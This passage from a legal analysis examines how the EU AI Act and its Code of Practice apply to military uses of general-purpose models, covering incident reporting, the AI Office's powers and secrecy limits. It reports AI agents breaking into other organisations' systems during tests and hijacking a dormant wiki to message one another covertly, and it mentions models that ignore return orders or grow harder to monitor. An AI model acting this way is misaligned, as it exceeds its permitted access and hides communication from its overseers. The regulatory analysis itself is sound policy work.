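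In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to design AI for weapons. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling. In December 2025, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon announced that xAI's Grok would follow. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 leaves little room for restrictions in later contracts, and in February he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

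| Developer and model | On the EU market? | Is the defence use exclusively military? | Who is the provider? | What should the assessment add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT models | Yes | Anduril's drone defences are, if it sells them only to armed forces | OpenAI, including for versions it trains on Anduril's data | Tests with military tools, and whether its safety software still works on classified networks |
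| Google, Gemini | Yes | Partly, because GenAI.mil also serves for office work | Google | The effect of wide access across the department |
| xAI, Grok | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | xAI | The same, and any safeguards that xAI removes for the department |

The Anduril partnership could also produce a model too narrow to fall under Chapter V, such as one that only classifies radar tracks as birds or drones. If Anduril also sold the finished system to a European airport, the system would become dual-use.

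A pledge like Google's would not change a developer's duty to assess the named risks. But a developer that abandons such a pledge should check whether its risk assessment relied on it, for instance by assuming that no military customer would connect the model to weapons.

### Would a European developer have only its contract?

Constantin concludes from the military exclusion that a European developer refusing a military use could rely only on its contract. This is true of the AI Act in one respect, since the Act doesn't oblige a ministry to respect a developer's usage policy, but it goes too far as a description of European law.

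Anthropic's contract did not protect it, because the department wanted new terms and no contract can force a customer to keep buying on the old ones. Anthropic won in California on grounds of free speech, due process and the limits of the statute Hegseth had invoked. No AI regulator was involved in the American case, so the lack of one in Europe would not leave a European company worse off.

A European developer could also go to court. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to conduct a business whenever a state is implementing EU law. Directive 2009/81/EC, on defence procurement, lets authorities exclude a bidder that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to a state's security, but gives the bidder a right to have the decision reviewed. Under *Privacy International*, a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. In its defence,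 a government could rely on Article 346 of the Treaty, which lets it set aside procurement rules for arms. Judges also tend to defer to governments on security, and the Washington court deferred in a case about software that Anthropic also sells to ordinary businesses.

The Act can also support a developer's refusal. Suppose a ministry wants a model to steer armed drones, and the developer's tests show that the model sometimes ignores an order to return, which is evidence of loss of control. If the developer found the risk to the Union unacceptable and could not reduce it, the Code would require it to withhold or restrict the model. The developer could then tell the ministry that it was following the law rather than its own preferences.

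Most refusals would not fit this pattern. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude might make lethal mistakes, which would rarely be a systemic risk at Union level. A developer that refused to support domestic surveillance would have to show that the model itself created a large-scale risk to fundamental rights across the Union. Either argument could succeed, but Chapter V would not help a developer that refused on ethical grounds alone.

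The hardest version of the case is one in which a government compels a developer to supply its model. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and European states also have requisition powers. If a Member State ordered a developer to hand over a model without safeguards, the developer could reply that Article 55 still required it to mitigate systemic risks. The state would answer that national security is its sole responsibility under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The Court of Justice has never ruled on this conflict for an AI model.

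## How the AI Office could learn of military risks and act on them

Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov to do, and the AI Office is even further removed from that use. It can learn of a military risk from documents developers send it, from others who come forward, or by asking questions and testing models itself.

### What developers send

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories with systemic-risk models owe the AI Office three kinds of document.

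| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What the signatory may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, on how the company manages systemic risk | Within five business days of internal approval | Nothing |
| Model Report, on why a model's risks are acceptable | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | Passages that national security laws require the signatory to redact |
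| Serious-incident report | Two to 15 days after the signatory learns of its model's involvement | Whatever other EU law requires it to redact |

The Code does not limit the exception for Model Reports to the laws of Member States, so it also covers American secrecy law. The exception for incident reports is narrower, so if the US military classified the details of an accident, the Code would not allow an American developer to omit them. The developer would have to choose between following the Code and following American law, and would presumably follow American law.

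A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the signatory intends to do. The root cause analysis can wait until the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

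Providers that have not signed the Code must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but they do not have to send the AI Office a Model Report. The developer of a smaller model, such as the one EdgeRunner AI turned into EdgeRunner Medium, normally sends nothing unless the AI Office asks.

### Whether a defence deal would appear

A Framework describes procedures, so it would not normally mention a new defence contract. The Model Report is more likely to reveal military use, because it must describe how people have used the model and how the signatory expects them to use it. It must also describe the versions on the market or in use, including differences in their safeguards and risks, so a defence version that refuses fewer requests should appear there.

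But the Code does not require the signatory to name its customers, so the AI Office might learn only that public authorities use the model for planning and analysis. It could then ask for the detailed description of the systems containing the model, which signatories must keep for at least ten years after release. That description covers only what the signatory knows, and it may know little about a tool that a contractor built for a ministry.

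A classified test result is less likely to reach the AI Office. The Model Report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, but if a ministry tests the model and keeps the result to itself, the developer has nothing to report. If the ministry shares the result under secrecy rules, the developer may redact it. Reports from independent outside evaluators are even easier to withhold, because the signatory includes them only as far as its confidentiality obligations allow, and an ordinary non-disclosure agreement could be enough to keep them out.

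The AI Office might then learn what a developer changed after a secret test but not why. If a secret test showed that a model could plan attacks on power grids and the developer added safeguards, the Model Report would have to describe the safeguards. Mistral's Large 4 may already be such a case, since unnamed state authorities tested a less restricted version before its release. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, any relevant results that Mistral received belong in its Model Report unless secrecy law prevents this.

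### The powers to ask, test and order

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out the Commission's powers over model providers. The European Commission's pages *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* give the current wording of those three articles.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn the provider of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. Because a request must help assess compliance, the Commission could ask whether a developer had tested its defence version without refusals, but it would have trouble justifying a question about how a ministry chooses its targets.

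Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. It can bring in independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This power suits military cases well because the AI Office can test a copy that the developer holds without entering a military network or learning about any operation. Under the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, the AI Office could also demand access to the defence version.

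Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the ordinary duties in Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The Commission therefore has to evaluate a model before it can demand mitigation, and a newspaper report about a military accident is not enough. The wording does not attach the same condition to a recall, but every measure must be "necessary and appropriate", which the Commission would struggle to show without having tested the model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, an outcome that a developer with secret contracts might well prefer.

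Article 101 supports these powers with fines of up to 3% of a large provider's worldwide turnover. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving incomplete information, denying access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. It has to hear the provider before it decides.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office received information about incidents before it could demand such information. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials' remarks published by Euronext.

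On 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had been asked about safety. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

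The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use once it is available to the public.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and Euractiv reports that the company then risks a fine.

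The reporting system had its first public test in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed an incident report, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the incident had happened in the spring. Outside researchers found the posts on the open internet, but they could not have done so on a classified network.

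The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

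In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

People familiar with the matter expect formal proceedings in December or January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

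None of the subjects that officials or journalists have described is military. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), Regnier said the August questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. The questionnaires may contain unreported questions, and some of the known ones are relevant to defence. For example, a full answer about theft should cover copies of a model on a customer's servers. The question about monitoring is easier to sidestep. If it concerns only publicly available models, as Euractiv's account suggests, a developer could leave out a version on a military network.

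The dispute over the summer incidents could also affect defence work. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, argues that the Act's research exclusion covers the tests because one company was evaluating an unreleased model internally. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exclusion prevails, a developer could try to use it for a new model it is testing with a ministry. That argument would be weak for a defence version of a released model, which the Commission treats as already on the market.

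### Secrecy and who may see what

Under the Act, developers cannot refuse a request for information on grounds of confidentiality. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information when handling what they receive. It also limits requests to data that the authorities strictly need, which would help a developer resist a broad demand for everything concerning a defence contract.

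A Member State has a stronger right to withhold information. Under Article 346(1)(a) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it does not have to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security. Mistral could not invoke this right to avoid a question about Pendragon, the French army's robotic unit, but the French government could classify the answer and forbid Mistral to give it. Mistral could also argue that Article 346 counts as "other EU law" under the Code's rule on incident reports, and redact its report on that basis.

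The government's claim would not necessarily be enough. In 2009, in cases about customs duties on imported military equipment, the Court of Justice held that a state relying on the predecessor of Article 346 must prove that it needs the exemption. The Court added that officials' duty of confidentiality can be enough to protect sensitive data. The Commission could argue the same about the confidentiality duties in Article 78. That argument would be stronger for a developer's test results than for the details of an operation.

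An American developer cannot rely on Article 346, because the United States is not a Member State. Article 91 also contains no exception for foreign secrecy law. The Code's permission to redact a Model Report would not protect the company from a formal request, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could in principle fine a company for withholding information that American law forbids it to disclose, but it would probably avoid that dispute if it could get what it needed by testing the model.

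Foreign governments can also limit access to the models themselves. White reported that members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July 2026 about American control over access to frontier models. If the US government barred a developer from giving foreigners access to a particular version, the AI Office could not evaluate that version, even if its powers under Article 92 were clear.

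The AI Office's staff is another constraint. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that the office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This expertise is useful for testing a model's hacking skills, but much less useful for judging how much a model could help with missile guidance.

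The figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a parliamentary question, and the answer does not mention security clearances. Commission officials need a clearance to see EU information classified as confidential or above, and a clearance for EU secrets does not entitle them to see those of a Member State or the United States. The scientific panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality, but these are not security clearances. The EU and the US have had an agreement on classified information since 2007, but it does not allow a company to release American secrets on its own authority.

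Uuk's newsletter also reports that The Future Society and other civil society groups have asked the EU, in an open letter, to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations, for instance about evaluation results. The letter is not about defence, but that is where the AI Office has the least chance of checking a declaration against other evidence.

### A fatal error in a military operation

Suppose a Member State's army is fighting in a country outside the Union. Its officers use a planning tool that a contractor built on a systemic-risk model. The model's developer has signed the Code and sells the same model to European businesses. On 1 March, the tool summarises an informant's report and leaves out a sentence about families sheltering in a warehouse. An officer approves a strike on the warehouse, and 30 people die.

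**Is this a reportable serious incident?** It probably is, for the same reasons as in the earlier example of two soldiers killed in a misdirected convoy, even though these deaths occurred outside the Union. The developer could again object that the Act excludes the planning tool, but no court has ruled on that objection, so a cautious developer would report the incident.

The answer is different if the summary was accurate and the officer ordered the strike knowing who was inside. The Code's deadlines apply when the "involvement" of a model led, directly or indirectly, to a death. Taken literally, this would require the developer to report every deadly strike that the army planned with the tool, including lawful attacks on enemy soldiers. The drafters are unlikely to have intended that. A workable rule would cover only deaths that result from a fault in the model or a failure of its safeguards.

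**Who knows?**

| Who | What they probably know | Must they tell the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| The army | The strike, the deaths and perhaps the missing sentence | No |
| The contractor | What the tool's logs show, if the army shares them | No, if the tool is purely military |
| The developer | Nothing, until someone tells it or the press reports the case | Yes, once it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved |

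The contractor could inform the AI Office voluntarily. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a reporting channel for firms that build on models and a tool for whistleblowers. But an employee who used either to disclose classified information could be committing a crime, and the EU's whistleblower directive does not affect national secrecy laws.

The developer would most likely learn of the case from journalists. The Code requires signatories to review media reports for possible incidents, so the developer cannot rely on the army to contact it. If a newspaper named the tool on 20 March and the contractor confirmed the model's role on 24 March, the ten days would end by 3 April. A developer that already knew its model was in the tool should count from 20 March.

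The AI Office could ask the developer what it knew about the strike, whether it had tested how reliably the model summarises reports, and whether its contracts require customers to tell it about faults. The Office could also demand access to the model, give it several hundred invented reports that each mention civilians, and count how often the summaries leave the civilians out, a result that no government could plausibly classify.

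The AI Office has powers only over the model's developer. Article 91 applies only to the provider, and the contractor is not a provider unless it modified the model heavily enough to become one. The ministry does not have to answer the AI Office, and Article 346 would protect it if anyone claimed otherwise.

If the tests showed that the model often drops important sentences, hospitals and engineering firms using it would be at risk too. But the Commission could demand mitigation only if the evaluation raised a serious concern about a *systemic* risk, and this one might not qualify, since an older model might make the same mistake more often. The developer would probably correct the fault anyway for its other customers, but the army would benefit only if it installed the new version. If the developer had never reported the deaths, the Commission could try to fine it for that, even though it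 could not force the developer to correct the fault.
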